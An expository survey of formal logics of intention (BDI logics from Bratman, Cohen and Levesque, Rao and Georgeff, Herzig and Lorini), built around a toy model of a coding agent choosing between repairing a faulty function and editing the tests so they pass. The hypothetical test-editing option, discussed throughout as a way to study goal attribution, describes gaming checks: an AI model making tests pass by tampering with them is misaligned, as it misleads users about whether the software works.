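# Logics of goal attribution for artificial agents

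## What a logic of goals has to express

To attribute a goal to an agent is to say, on stated grounds, that it has a certain goal or intention. A logic of goal attribution is a formal language for such statements, with rules for what follows from them. It takes ordinary propositional logic, with its signs for "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and "if and only if" (↔), and adds an operator I, so that I p means "the agent intends that p". These logics were developed in philosophy and artificial intelligence from the late 1980s on, when researchers wanted to specify software agents in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). The researchers drew on the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman, especially his book Bratman (1987), which treats intentions as elements of partial plans. The resulting logics are called BDI logics, and *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015)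 surveys the main ones. Thirty years after Bratman's book, *BDI logics for BDI architectures* (Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, 2017) still found no logical account of intention on which the field agreed.

These logics address the practical question of what an agent was trying to make happen. Suppose a coding agent, a program that reads and changes software on a user's behalf, takes over a project in which some tests fail, and an hour later the tests pass. The agent may have been aiming for a working program, with the passing tests as a sign of one, or it may have been aiming for passing tests, by whatever route. A log that records only the test results would be the same in both cases, but the difference matters to a user who is about to hand over the next task. An interpreter can adopt what Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, treating the program as a rational agent whose beliefs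 and desires explain its behaviour, but must still say what someone is committed to when they claim that the agent intended the tests to pass.

### The test-suite model

A small model makes the question exact. It has four states and three atomic sentences, or atoms: *pass* (all the tests pass), *correct* (the program does what its specification asks) and *slow* (the program takes a long time to run). The agent starts in s0, where all three are false, and can take one of three actions. *Repair* replaces the faulty function with one that gives the right results but runs slowly. *Edit* changes the tests until they accept the faulty results. *Wait* changes nothing.

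| State | How the agent gets there | *pass* | *correct* | *slow* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | starting point | false | false | false |
| s1 | *repair* | true | true | true |
| s2 | *edit* | true | false | false |
| s3 | *wait* | false | false | false |

Each action is deterministic, meaning it has only one possible outcome. The agent knows all of this, including where it is and what each action would do, so ignorance cannot explain an odd goal attribution.

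*Correct* and *slow* are true at exactly the same state, s1. The two properties have little to do with each other in general, but the only correct function this agent can reach is slow. Similarly, s0 and s3 agree on every atom, although the agent starts at s0 and ends up at s3 after doing nothing. No combination of atoms can distinguish these two states, which is one reason hybrid logic gives states their own names, called nominals.

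### Possible states and the goal operator

A state is a complete way things could be, in which every sentence is either true or false. Philosophers usually call this a "possible world", and possible-worlds semantics explains an attitude such as knowledge or intention by the states it leaves open. Wooldridge's *Logical Foundations* illustrates this with a poker player who holds the ace of spades and wants to work out her opponents' cards. She lists every possible deal and rules out those that conflict with what she knows, such as those in which somebody else has the ace. She knows whatever is true in all the remaining deals. An accessibility relation records the result by linking each state to the states that the agent's knowledge leaves open there. The same device works for beliefs, for actions (*repair* links s0 only to s1) and for goals.

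In the case of goals, the relation links a state s to the states compatible with everything the agent intends at s. Together these make up the agent's goal set, G(s), and the operator has this truth clause:

I p is true at s if and only if p is true at every state in G(s).

At s0 the agent has not acted yet, so the members of G(s0) are outcomes, and I *pass* means that the agent intends the tests to pass after it acts.

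If the goal set at s0 is {s1}, then I *pass*, I *correct* and I *slow* are all true, because all three atoms are true at s1. This agent intends that the tests pass, that the program be correct and that it be slow. If the goal set is {s1, s2} instead, I *pass* is still true, because *pass* is true at both states, but I *correct* and I *slow* are false, because *correct* and *slow* are false at s2. This second agent is indifferent to whether the program is correct. It doesn't intend an incorrect program, because I ¬*correct* is true only if *correct* is false throughout the goal set, and *correct* is true at s1. In English, "it didn't intend the program to be correct" can express indifference or hostility, but the formulas ¬I *correct* and I ¬*correct* distinguish the two.

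The goal sets also differ in which actions serve them. Only *repair* leads into {s1}, whereas *repair* and *edit* both lead into {s1, s2}. An observer who assumes that the agent acts on its intentions can rule out {s1} after seeing it edit the tests, but can't rule out either set after seeing it repair the function.

Logicians call an operator with a truth clause of this form normal. *Logical Foundations* gives two properties of every normal operator, stating them for knowledge. For intention, the first is that I(p → q) → (I p → I q) is always true, and the second is that if p is a logical truth, then so is I p. The second looks strange because it makes every agent intend that the tests pass or do not pass, which nobody has to bring about. In the test-suite model, whatever holds at all four states also counts as intended, which is stranger still. By the truth clause, an agent with goal set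 {s1, s2} intends that the program be correct if and only if it is slow.

### Four closure principles

An operator is closed under a relation between sentences if, whenever it applies to one sentence, it also applies to every sentence that stands in that relation to the first. In *Hyperintensional Intention*, Khaitovich and Özgün (2025) state four closure principles for intention. Two of the principles use another operator, ⊞, which Khaitovich and Özgün read as "it is a priori that" or "the agent knows that", depending on the example. Formally, ⊞p is true when p holds at every state in the model.

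1. Closure under logical entailment: if p → q is a logical truth, then so is I p → I q.
2. Closure under necessary entailment: if ⊞(p → q) is true, then so is I p → I q.
3. Closure under logical equivalence: if p ↔ q is a logical truth, then so is I p ↔ I q.
4. Closure under necessary equivalence: if ⊞(p ↔ q) is true, then so is I p ↔ I q.

The test-suite model illustrates all four kinds of closure. If intention is closed under logical entailment, an agent that intends *pass* also intends *pass* ∨ *slow*. If it is closed under necessary entailment, an agent that intends *correct* also intends *pass*, since in this model the program is correct only where the tests pass. Closure under logical equivalence yields uncontroversial inferences, such as the step from I(*pass* ∧ *correct*) to I(*correct* ∧ *pass*). Closure under necessary equivalence yields I *correct* ↔ I *slow*, because the two atoms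 are true at the same state.

A normal operator obeys all four principles, because if q is true wherever p is true, and p is true throughout the goal set, then q is true throughout the goal set. Necessary entailment is the strongest principle and implies the other three. Logical equivalence is the weakest, so a logic that rejects it must reject the others too. A logic is called hyperintensional if it can treat two sentences differently even when they are true at exactly the same states. Only such a logic can attribute *correct* to the agent without *slow*.

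Logicians often excuse closure for knowledge as an idealisation, because a perfect reasoner would know the consequences of what it knows. Khaitovich and Özgün hold that this excuse does not work for intention, and they say that any logic that validates even one of the four suffers from the problem of side effects. A side effect is something the agent expects its action to bring about but does not aim at. For example, an agent that repairs the function might expect slowness without aiming at it. Whether agents intend such side effects is an old dispute.

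### Desires, goals and intentions

So far we have taken the goal set as given, without explaining what makes it right to say that an agent has one goal set and not another. Herzig and Lorini (2009), in *Individual and Collective Intentionality*, give four reasons why an agent's desires, the obvious starting point, cannot drive action by themselves. Desires can conflict, as when someone wants to marry Ann and also wants to marry Beth. The agent may believe that some of its desires are impossible to satisfy. Opportunities change as the world changes. And an agent with limited resources cannot work out a new plan at every moment.

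The test-suite model contains a case like that of Ann and Beth. An agent may favour correct programs and also favour fast ones, even though no state makes *correct* ∧ ¬*slow* true. Desires can conflict in this way without difficulty, but if the agent had both as goals, its goal set would be empty, because no state satisfies both. Every sentence is true at all members of an empty set, so by the truth clause the agent would intend everything, including contradictions. Logicians therefore normally require the goal set to have at least one member.

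The terms desire, goal and intention need fixed meanings. A desire is what an agent would like, a goal is what it has selected to pursue, and an intention is a goal it is committed to achieving by its own action. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, illustrates the difference between desire and intention. He can rationally want to play basketball today and to finish his paper today, knowing that he cannot do both, but he would be open to criticism if he intended both.

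The operator I takes a sentence, while "intend" in English usually takes a verb, as in "the agent intends *to repair* the function." Some philosophers think this grammatical difference is significant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) records their complaint that "I intend that I will have got home" leaves out the agent's own action, and a possible reply that the intention is to get home by going home. Herzig and Lorini use a similar translation, in which an intention to do something is an intention to be in a state where one has just done it. The translation loses nothing in the test-suite model, since exactly one action leads to each outcome.

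### Bratman's theory of intention

Bratman's theory explains why an agent would have intentions in addition to desires and beliefs. Earlier philosophers had often tried to reduce intentions to some combination of the two, which he denies is possible. An intention is, in his phrase, a "conduct-controlling" attitude that settles what to do, while a desire only influences conduct. An intention can even settle a choice that desires and beliefs leave open, as when two options look equally good and the agent picks one and plans around it.

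Plans are most clearly useful to an agent short of time. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, observe that deliberation takes time, and that the world may meanwhile change in ways that undermine the assumptions behind it. Plans reduce what the agent still has to think about. Someone who plans to attend a meeting at a certain hour has a definite problem to solve (how to get there), can ignore options that would make her miss it, and can reason about the rest of her day on the assumption that she will be there.

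Bratman and colleagues call the middle part of that example filtering. Their architecture checks each new option for compatibility with the agent's existing plans, and normally only compatible options are weighed. Plans must also be stable, because they could not filter options if the agent reconsidered them at every turn. But never reconsidering would be foolish, so the architecture has an override that reopens a plan under certain conditions. Their robot, Rosie, sets off to mend a video display with a replacement tube and finds on arrival that somebody has turned the contrast off. She reconsiders and turns it up, which is far cheaper than using a new tube. In another version, she finds that the old tube is repairable, weighs repair against replacement at length, and chooses repair, but the benefit is too small to justify the deliberation. No override gets every such case right, since making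 the robot less likely to reconsider needlessly also makes it more likely to miss a good opportunity.

Plans are also partial. One can decide to buy a book and leave open how to pay for it. Consistency therefore depends on how much of the plan the agent has filled in. Spending all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy the book in cash, but not with a plan that leaves the payment method open. As time passes, the agent must fill in the steps it believes the plan now requires. Bratman and colleagues call this means-end coherence, and it is the part of the theory that ties an intended outcome to particular actions. A coding agent that intends *pass* but never chooses between *repair* and *edit* is incoherent in this sense.

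Bratman's consistency requirement has two grades. Intentions are weakly consistent if they fit together into one plan without internal contradiction, and strongly consistent if that plan also fits the agent's beliefs. Strong consistency is the one that matters for coordination, because an agent plans for the world it believes it is in. It does not require the agent to believe that it will do what it intends. Bratman describes intending to stop at a bookshop on the way home while knowing that, once on his bicycle, he tends to forget such things. He does not believe that he will stop, but his intention is still strongly consistent because he does not believe that he won't.

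Another case in the same paper separates intending from trying. An ambidextrous player plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and wins a reward for hitting the target in either. The player knows that the machines are linked so that hitting both targets is impossible. Each target is difficult, so trying for both is a sensible way to raise the odds of hitting one. If trying to hit a target implied intending to hit it, the player would have two intentions that he knows cannot both succeed, and would be irrational. He isn't, so Bratman concludes that he tries to hit each target without intending to hit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hugh McCann's objection that this multiplies intention-like states, and the alternative view that the player intends to hit each target and that consistency is a pressure good reasons can outweigh. Both views complicate goal attribution.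 On Bratman's view, what an agent tries to make happen can differ from what it intends, and on the alternative, the consistency requirement has exceptions.

A logic of goals also has to express when an intention ends. As Meyer and colleagues summarise Bratman's view, an agent gives up an intention when it has achieved it, when it believes that achieving it is impossible, or when it abandons a further intention that this one was meant to serve. In Herzig and Lorini's version of the last condition, the agent has achieved the further intention instead of abandoning it. Both versions seem right, because in either case the original intention no longer serves a purpose.

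Philosophers disagree about whether these requirements on intention are binding. Bratman originally defended them on pragmatic grounds, arguing that agents who keep their intentions consistent, coherent and stable get more of what they want in the long run. Critics saw a dilemma. If the long-run benefit gives the agent a reason in each case, then a foolish decision can create a reason to carry it out. If it doesn't, the theory recommends a habit of reasoning that is sometimes irrational in the case at hand. Bratman has since added other defences, and some philosophers, including Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, deny that there are any such requirements beyond the ordinary reasons for acting one way or another. The dispute matters less for logic than for philosophy, because a specification can be useful without being a law of reason. Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* offers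 its principles as specifications for artificial agents and as an approximation to a theory of human action. Since a program can fail to meet a specification, nobody should assume that a given program satisfies these principles.

### Achieving and maintaining

Bratman's examples mostly concern things that are not yet true. Herzig and Lorini distinguish intentions to achieve something, such as becoming rich, from intentions to maintain something, such as staying alive. An agent can have p as a goal to achieve only if it does not already believe that p. An agent has p as a goal to maintain when it believes that p and intends that p be true from now on. They write this as Bel p ∧ Intend G p, where Bel means belief and G is the temporal operator "from now on", which is unrelated to the goal set G(s).

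In the test-suite model, *pass* can only be an achievement goal at s0, while ¬*slow* could be a maintenance goal. Maintaining ¬*slow* rules out s1, and achieving *pass* rules out s3. This leaves the goal set {s2}, and only *edit* leads there. Suppose a user asks for passing tests and warns against any loss of speed. An agent that adopts both goals will tamper with the tests, and under the truth clause, it will also intend the program to be incorrect.

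Goals to achieve also violate the closure principles for a reason unrelated to side effects. An agent with goal set {s2} has *pass* ∧ ¬*slow* as a goal to achieve because the conjunction is false at s0. But ¬*slow* alone is not a goal to achieve because it is already true at s0. Herzig and Lorini accept this consequence and list the inference from intending p ∧ q to intending p and intending q among the principles a logic of intention should not have.

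### Six demands

*Logical Foundations* lists seven properties of intention that Cohen and Levesque took from Bratman. Merging some of these and adding the points about inference gives six requirements for a logic of goals.

1. Intentions are consistent with one another and with the agent's beliefs. Whatever the agent intends for a given time could all come about together, as far as it believes.
2. Intending leaves room for failure. From I p it follows neither that p will be true nor that the agent believes it will.
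3. Intentions persist, and the agent tries again after a failed attempt, until it has one of the recognised grounds for giving up.
4. Intentions bear on action. The logic connects what the agent intends with what it can do, and with the options it no longer considers.
5. An agent need not intend everything that comes with what it intends.
6. Something nevertheless follows from an attribution. If an agent intends p and intends q for the same time, it intends p ∧ q.

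The last demand, which philosophers call agglomeration, is the most open to challenge. Khaitovich and Özgün adopt it but grant that it is contentious, since one critic objects that it leads agents towards a single enormous intention covering everything they plan. Herzig and Lorini reject it for intentions about what will *eventually* be so, because a traveller may intend to be in Bordeaux at some point and in Frankfurt at some point without intending to be in both at once. For the same reason, they allow an agent to intend p and to intend ¬p. The demands for consistency and agglomeration therefore mention a time, which deals with the traveller example but not with the objection about a single enormous intention.

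The plain goal-set operator meets some of these demands. If the goal set is non-empty and contains only outcomes the agent believes it can reach, the agent's intentions are consistent and agglomerate. The agent can also fail to do what it intends, because I *pass* is true at s0 whatever the agent does later. But for the same reason, the truth clause allows an agent with goal set {s1} to wait forever, or to have a different goal set a moment later. Constraints on actions and on change over time could fix that. The demand about what accompanies an intended outcome is harder to meet. Since *correct* and *slow* are true at the same state, no goal set makes I *correct* true and I *slow* false.

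## Intention defined from belief, choice and persistence

The truth clause for I does not connect goals with action or time. Cohen and Levesque (1990) made both connections without giving intention its own operator, by defining it as a preference that the agent sticks to and expects to satisfy by its own action. Meyer and colleagues find this surprising in a theory built on Bratman, who denied that intentions reduce to other attitudes. But the definition keeps the number of basic operators small, and Creel (2005) reports in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* that the theory has been used in industrial robotics and in software for teams of agents.

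Meyer and colleagues simplify the definitions. Their version is easier to apply than the original and differs mainly in how it treats the agent's confidence that it will succeed.

### Time, belief and preference

Time in this logic is linear. Each state has at most one next state, so a state determines everything that happens after it. Two actions can take place at once only if they lead to the same next state. The formula Happ(a, p) means that the agent is about to do a and that p will be true immediately afterwards. The logic has no separate operator for what the agent could do. F p means that p is true now or later, G p means that p is true from now on, and p U q means that p stays true until q becomes true.

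The test-suite model has three arrows leaving s0, so it needs a small change to fit. Three starting states, r0, e0 and w0, replace s0. All three atoms are false at each of them, but at r0 the agent is about to repair, at e0 to edit and at w0 to wait. These actions lead to s1, s2 and s3, where the histories end. An undecided agent is now modelled as one that does not know which starting state it is in. It still knows what each action does, and it recognises the result once it has acted.

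Bel p is true when p is true at every state in the agent's belief set, the set of states it thinks it might be in. The belief set is never empty, and the agent is always right about what it does and does not believe. Pref p is true when p is true at every state the agent prefers. Cohen and Levesque require these preferred states to be a non-empty subset of the belief set. This requirement, called strong realism, means the agent chooses only among futures it thinks may be the actual one.

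Strong realism makes Bel p → Pref p valid. An agent that believes the tests are failing therefore "prefers" that they are failing, but this only means that they are failing now in every future it would choose. It can still prefer F *pass*, meaning that the tests eventually pass. The result is more awkward for beliefs about the future, because an agent that is certain its server will crash tonight also prefers the crash, even if it would like to avoid one.

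### The three definitions

The first definition picks out something the agent has yet to bring about:

AGoal p = Pref F p ∧ Bel ¬p

An agent has an achievement goal that p if it prefers p to be true at some time and believes that p is false now. Under the plain goal operator, every agent has the odd goal that the tests pass or do not pass. The belief condition rules this out as an achievement goal, because no agent believes it is false.

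The second definition adds commitment:

PGoal p = AGoal p ∧ (AGoal p U (Bel p ∨ Bel G ¬p ∨ c))

The agent has a persistent goal that p if it keeps the achievement goal until it believes that p is true, believes that p will never be true, or finds that some further condition c, the escape clause, holds. Meyer and colleagues explain the escape clause with a student who returns to the dormitory late at night without a key and plans to climb over the wall. Another student arrives and opens the door. The first student gives up the climb, although he has not climbed the wall and does not think it impossible. Without the escape clause, it would follow that he never had a persistent goal of climbing. If c is "the door is open", he did have that goal and was right to drop it.

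The third definition brings in the agent's own action:

Intend p = PGoal p ∧ Bel F ∃a Happ(a, p)

Here *a* ranges over the agent's own actions. The last clause excludes things the agent wants but expects to happen without its action, such as good weather.

### How much commitment is enough

The theory leaves c unspecified, but the strength of the agent's commitment depends on it. If c is never true, the agent is what Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call fanatically committed. If c is true from the start, every achievement goal counts as persistent, so commitment adds no constraint. Meyer and colleagues leave c out of their main definition because it is hard to say anything general about it.

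Singh (1991), in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, argues against the obvious choice of c, which releases an agent from an intention only when its reason for the intention lapses. Joe intends to go to Mars because he wants a place in the history books, but gives up when he realises that he doesn't want to go through the training. This choice of c would not release him, because he still wants the place in the history books and could still go. Singh considers letting agents drop any intention that has become too burdensome, but then an agent keeps an intention exactly as long as keeping it is worthwhile. To apply that rule, the agent must keep working out what is worthwhile, and intentions were supposed to save it that work.

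Singh proposes treating commitment as an amount. The agent decides how much effort a goal deserves when it adopts the intention, and reconsiders only after putting in well over that amount or running out of safe methods that take little effort. This handles Joe's case if the training takes more effort than he had been prepared to put in. The proposal requires costs and utilities, which Cohen and Levesque's logic does not contain.

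### An agent that believes it will repair

Suppose the coding agent correctly believes that it will repair the function. Its belief set is {r0}, and its preferred states must be a non-empty subset of it, so they are also {r0}. Does the agent intend the program to be slow?

The agent prefers F *slow*, because *slow* is true at s1, which follows r0. It believes ¬*slow*, because the program is not slow yet. It keeps this achievement goal until it reaches s1, where it believes *slow*. It also believes that its own action, the repair, will make *slow* true. This satisfies all the clauses, so the agent intends *slow*, just as it intends *pass* and *correct*.

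The agent's wishes did not affect this result. An agent that regrets the slowness and an agent that chose the repair to slow the program down have the same belief set, and so the same preferred states, if both are sure that they will repair. Strong realism lets an agent choose among the futures it considers possible. If the agent is certain of its next action and nothing else in the model can vary, it has only one such future.

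Yet Meyer and colleagues report, correctly, that the following side-effect principle is invalid in this logic:

Bel(p → q) → (Intend p → Intend q)

The principle is so strong that its failure means little. An agent that intends p believes p is false, and therefore believes p → q for every q. If the principle were valid, an agent with one intention would intend everything.

A more interesting version replaces Bel(p → q) with Bel G(p → q), so that the agent believes q will accompany p at all future times as well. Creel lists this among the principles that fail for persistent goals. The principle can fail because q is already true. If the program were already slow, the agent could not have *slow* as an achievement goal. The principle can also fail because the agent's beliefs change. Suppose the agent has to wait before repairing the program and meanwhile discovers a fast correct function. It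 stops preferring *slow*, although it still thinks a slow program is possible, and continues to pursue *correct*. The agent therefore never had a persistent goal that the program be slow.

Neither happens in the test-suite model. The program is not slow at the start, and the agent's first action makes it slow before the agent can learn anything new. This case is therefore not a counterexample to the principle, although a single counterexample elsewhere is enough to make the principle invalid. An agent that prefers F p and believes G(p → q) also prefers F q, so only the clauses about present belief and persistence can separate the side effect from the aim.

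Those clauses have little to do with what an agent aims at. Meyer and colleagues mention a patient who intends to go to the dentist and believes that it will hurt. By these definitions, whether he intends the pain can depend on whether his tooth already hurts, or on whether he will hear of a painless dentist before his appointment. In *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007) concede that the theory avoids side effects "for the wrong reasons".

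### Belief in success

Meyer and colleagues explain the formula as meaning that the agent believes it *can* achieve p by its own action, but in linear time it means that the agent believes it *will*. Intend p therefore implies Bel F p, which conflicts with Bratman's example of the cyclist who intends to stop at the bookshop without believing that he will.

The coding agent can be in a similar position if it is unsure whether it will repair or edit, and prefers the future in which it repairs. Its belief set is {r0, e0} and its preferred set is {r0}. It intends *pass*, since it expects the tests to pass either way. The program is correct in the only future the agent prefers, but the agent does not intend *correct*, because at e0 its action will not produce a correct program.

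Cohen and Levesque's original definition is less demanding at the moment of intending. As Creel and colleagues describe it, an agent that intends p has a persistent goal of *having done* something that made p true. Immediately before acting, it must have believed that some action of its own would make p true, and must have accepted that the action it went on to perform might be the one. So the agent aims to be confident when it acts, but until then it need only think success possible.

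The complication deals with an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A man intends to kill his uncle. On the way to the uncle's house, the intention agitates him so much that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He caused his uncle's death, but he didn't do what he intended. The original definition gives this answer because he did not foresee that the accident would kill his uncle.

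Singh later identified another problem caused by the same complication. An agent with two intentions may not know in advance how it will interleave their steps, in which case it cannot meet the requirement to have foreseen the whole sequence. Creel and colleagues respond by distinguishing weak from strong intentions. A weak intention is a persistent goal of having brought p about by some action, and it requires no plan. A strong intention adds the agent's belief that it is now carrying out an action that will bring p about. An agent can hold several weak intentions and turn one into a strong intention when an opportunity arises. The drawback is that the nephew's accident counts as fulfilling his weak intention.

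Singh also observed that under this definition an agent cannot intend to repeat what it has just done, because an intention to do an action is a persistent goal of having done it, and the agent already believes that it has. Creel and colleagues answer that agents intend actions for the sake of results. A lumberjack can intend the next stroke of the axe because it will make a deeper cut than the last. The answer also covers a coding agent that runs the tests twice to check whether they give the same result each time, because the second run is meant to achieve something new, a comparison with the first.

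### Weak realism

The computer scientist David Sadek proposed relaxing the link between belief and preference. Under his weak realism, the preferred states need only overlap with the belief set. An agent can then believe p without preferring it, but it still cannot believe p and prefer ¬p.

The confident agent now has a choice again. Its belief set is still {r0}, but its preferred set can now be {r0, e0}. Such an agent expects to repair but has no preference between repairing and editing. It intends *pass*, but not *correct* or *slow*.

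Weak realism can even separate *correct* from *slow*, though only with an extra possibility. Add a starting state f0, from which a repair leads to a program that is both correct and fast. The agent is certain that it is not at f0, so its belief set remains {r0}. If its preferred set is {r0, f0}, it prefers F *correct* but not F *slow*, and so it intends the first without the second. An interpreter could make this attribution only by knowing how the agent regards a future that the agent has ruled out. That makes preference more like desire than Cohen and Levesque wanted it to be. (Other cures for side effects change the truth clause for preference itself.)

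### The goal of coming to believe

Andreas Herzig and Dominique Longin objected to the definition of an achievement goal. An agent gives up a goal when it believes that it has succeeded, so it should not have a goal that it could never believe it had achieved. In an example that Meyer and colleagues repeat, a general sends a message to an ally and is sure that he will never find out whether it arrived. On Cohen and Levesque's definition, he can have the achievement goal that the ally receive the message, and he could never tick it off. Herzig and Longin's definition excludes such goals:

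AGoal p = Pref F Bel p ∧ ¬Bel p

In the revised definition, the agent prefers to come to believe p. The second clause is also weaker, requiring only that the agent not believe p. This is an improvement for a coding agent that has not yet checked the program and so does not know whether it is correct. Under the original definition, such an agent could not have correctness as a goal.

But with the new first clause, the logic cannot distinguish an agent that wants the program to be correct from one that only wants to be convinced that it is. Herzig and Lorini list AGoal p ↔ AGoal Bel p as a theorem of the revised logic. It follows because an agent believes that it believes p exactly when it believes p. This makes no difference in the test-suite model, because the agent always recognises the state it has reached. But when an agent judges correctness by the tests, the user cares which of the two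 it wants.

### Indirect achievement and stronger commitment

In Meyer and colleagues' version, p has to be true immediately after the agent's own action. Sadek and Philippe Bretier pointed out that this excludes getting someone else to do the job. If the coding agent asks a second agent to repair the function, the tests are still failing just after the request. Their definition allows for a delay:

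Intend p = PGoal p ∧ Pref F ∃a Happ(a, F p)

Now p only has to hold at some time after the agent's action. The definition also replaces Bel with Pref, so the agent no longer has to believe it will succeed. The table compares the two definitions for agents that differ in what they believe and prefer.

| Belief set | Preferred set | Intends, on Meyer and colleagues' version | Intends, on Sadek and Bretier's |
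|---|---|---|---|
| {r0} | {r0} | *pass*, *correct*, *slow* | *pass*, *correct*, *slow* |
| {r0, e0} | {r0} | *pass* | *pass*, *correct*, *slow* |
| {r0, e0} | {r0, e0} | *pass* | *pass* |
| {r0}, under weak realism | {r0, e0} | *pass* | *pass* |

The second row shows what Sadek and Bretier gain. The undecided agent that prefers to repair now intends a correct program, though it also intends a slow one.

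Neither definition requires the action to *cause* the result. Herzig and Lorini object that someone who wants sunshine and has breakfast just before sunrise would count as intending the sun to shine. Allowing a delay makes this worse, since any earlier action would also qualify. They suggest replacing the clause about action with a belief that the other agents, nature included, will not see to it that p. The agent then has to act if p is to come about. This rules out the sunrise case but not the slowness in the coding agent case, because the agent really would cause it.

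Sadek and Bretier also considered a stronger commitment, under which an agent that intends p prefers to perform *every* action that it believes will lead to p. Critics, including Herzig, replied that this is too strong. Someone who intends to be in Paris on a weekend when the trains are on strike might be committed to stealing a car to get there. A coding agent that intended *pass* would likewise be committed to tampering with the tests as well as repairing the function.

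The critics assume that the definition covers actions the agent could take. Meyer and colleagues state the condition as Bel Happ(a, F p) → Pref F Happ(a, ⊤), where ⊤ is a sentence that is always true. This covers only actions the agent already believes it is about to perform, and every agent satisfies it under strong realism. An operator for possible action would be needed to express the stronger commitment that the critics attack. Emiliano Lorini and Herzig use one alongside Happ in their logic of attempts, where an agent succeeds whenever it tries to do something it can do.

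### Persistence and the actual future

Whether an agent has a persistent goal depends on what it will go on to prefer. A theorem of Cohen and Levesque illustrates this. If an agent has a persistent goal that p (with no escape clause), is never wrong when it believes p, and will not come to believe p impossible before it drops the goal, then p will eventually be true. The proof assumes that no agent pursues a goal forever, so the agent drops this one at some time. By the definition of persistence, it must by then have believed that p was true or that p was impossible. The third condition rules out the belief that p was impossible, so the agent believed p, and since it is never wrong about that, p was true.

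Singh's counterexample, which Creel quotes, concerns the German chancellor Helmut Kohl. Singh says that he can easily have the persistent goal that Kohl be on top of Mount Everest, while meeting the other conditions. The theorem then implies that Kohl will get there, even if neither of them tries. But the goal is harder to have than Singh says, because if Kohl never makes the climb and Singh one day loses interest, the definition implies that Singh never had the persistent goal. The theorem still holds, but the definition also implies that two agents with the same beliefs and preferences today can differ in what they intend today because of what one of them does next year.

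This also affects what an agent can know about itself. Meyer and colleagues say that if agents are always right about their preferences, they are also always right about their intentions. Creel holds that an agent can misjudge its commitments because it need not know that it will persist. Creel seems to be right, since an agent can know its present preferences without knowing its future ones.

Creel and colleagues deal with the Kohl example by assuming that agents don't procrastinate forever. If an agent has a persistent goal and will never come to think it impossible, it must at some time form a strong intention to achieve it. Herzig and Lorini instead derive persistence from a theory of how preferences change. When an event is compatible with what the agent prefers, the new preferred states are the ones the event leads to from the old ones. If the agent was going to come to believe p in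 all of its preferred futures, and still does not believe p after the event, then it will still come to believe p in all of them. The goal therefore survives until the agent believes p or an event occurs that is incompatible with its preferences. This account needs no unspecified condition c, and it makes the agent's commitment depend on its present state.

### Plans that become more specific

Meyer and colleagues point out that the logic leaves out how agents fill in partial plans, which is central to Bratman's theory. If someone decides to visit Paris and later decides to go by train, Cohen and Levesque's definitions can represent the two decisions only as separate persistent goals. They don't record that taking the train is a means of making the trip, so if the trip is cancelled, the traveller can drop the goal of taking the train only if that goal's escape clause covers the cancellation.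 *Refinement of intentions*, by Herzig, Perrussel and colleagues, addresses this problem.

The undecided coding agent has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. With the belief set {r0, e0}, it intends *pass* because it believes that it will do *something* that makes the tests pass. This is a fair description of a partial plan, but the logic does not require the agent to choose between repairing and editing before it acts, nor does it link the choice, once made, to the goal it serves.

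## Intention as a separate attitude in branching time

In Cohen and Levesque's logic, an agent that is certain of its next action may have only one future left to prefer. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) avoids this by making each possible world a tree whose branches are the courses of action still open to the agent. It also gives intention its own operator, so belief, goal and intention are all basic attitudes, none defined in terms of the others.

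### Worlds as trees

A time tree has a single past and a branching future. If we assume that nothing changes after the first action, the test-suite model is such a tree, with three branches leaving s0. The formula optional ψ is true at a point if ψ is true on at least one path from there, and inevitable ψ is true if ψ is true on every path. At s0, optional F *correct* is true because the agent can repair the function, but inevitable F *correct* is false because the agent could edit or wait instead.

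Branching-time models can represent what an agent doesn't know separately from what it hasn't decided. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, derive this separation from decision trees, in which the environment determines what happens at chance nodes and the agent chooses at decision nodes. They remove each chance node by splitting the tree into several, one for each possible outcome, and keep the decision nodes as branching points in each new tree. A coding agent that doesn't know whether it has permission to change the faulty function therefore has two belief trees, one with a repair branch and one without. An agent that knows its situation but hasn't decided what to do has one tree with several branches.

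Three accessibility relations link the agent's current situation to belief trees, goal trees and intention trees. Bel p is true if p is true now in every belief tree, and Goal p and Intend p are defined in the same way for goal trees and intention trees. In the simplest case, the agent forms a goal tree by cutting unwanted branches from a belief tree, and an intention tree by cutting the branches it has not committed to. Suppose the coding agent's belief tree has all three branches, its goal tree has *repair* and *edit*, and its intention tree has only *repair*. This agent believes it can make the tests pass, has the goal that they inevitably pass, and intends that the program inevitably be correct.

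### From goals to beliefs about options

An agent should not have goals that it believes are out of reach. Rao and Georgeff ensure this with a condition on the trees: for every belief tree, there is a goal tree that is a subtree of it. A subtree may lack some branches, but it agrees with the larger tree about everything at the points it keeps. The condition implies that an agent with the goal optional F *correct* also believes optional F *correct*:

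1. Since the agent has this goal, every goal tree contains a path to a correct program.
2. Take any belief tree. By the condition, one of its subtrees is a goal tree.
3. That subtree contains a path to a correct program.
4. The belief tree contains every path in its subtree, so it contains this one.
5. The same holds for every belief tree, so the agent believes optional F *correct*.

The argument fails for inevitability, because the belief tree can contain paths that its subtree lacks. The coding agent has the goal inevitable F *pass*, but it does not believe inevitable F *pass*, because it could wait. The principle Goal α → Bel α therefore holds only for what Rao and Georgeff call O-formulas, which contain no claim of inevitability outside an attitude operator. These include statements about options and facts about the present.

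Cohen and Levesque have roughly the reverse principle, that an agent prefers whatever it believes. They could not have used the subtree condition, because a single line of time has no branches to cut, so its only subtree is itself. With that condition, every future the agent believed possible would have to be one of its goal futures, so it could have as goals only things it already expected. In linear time, an agent has to choose between whole futures instead. Meyer and colleagues explain that Cohen and Levesque's many futures represent uncertainty about one real future, while Rao and Georgeff's branches represent real options.

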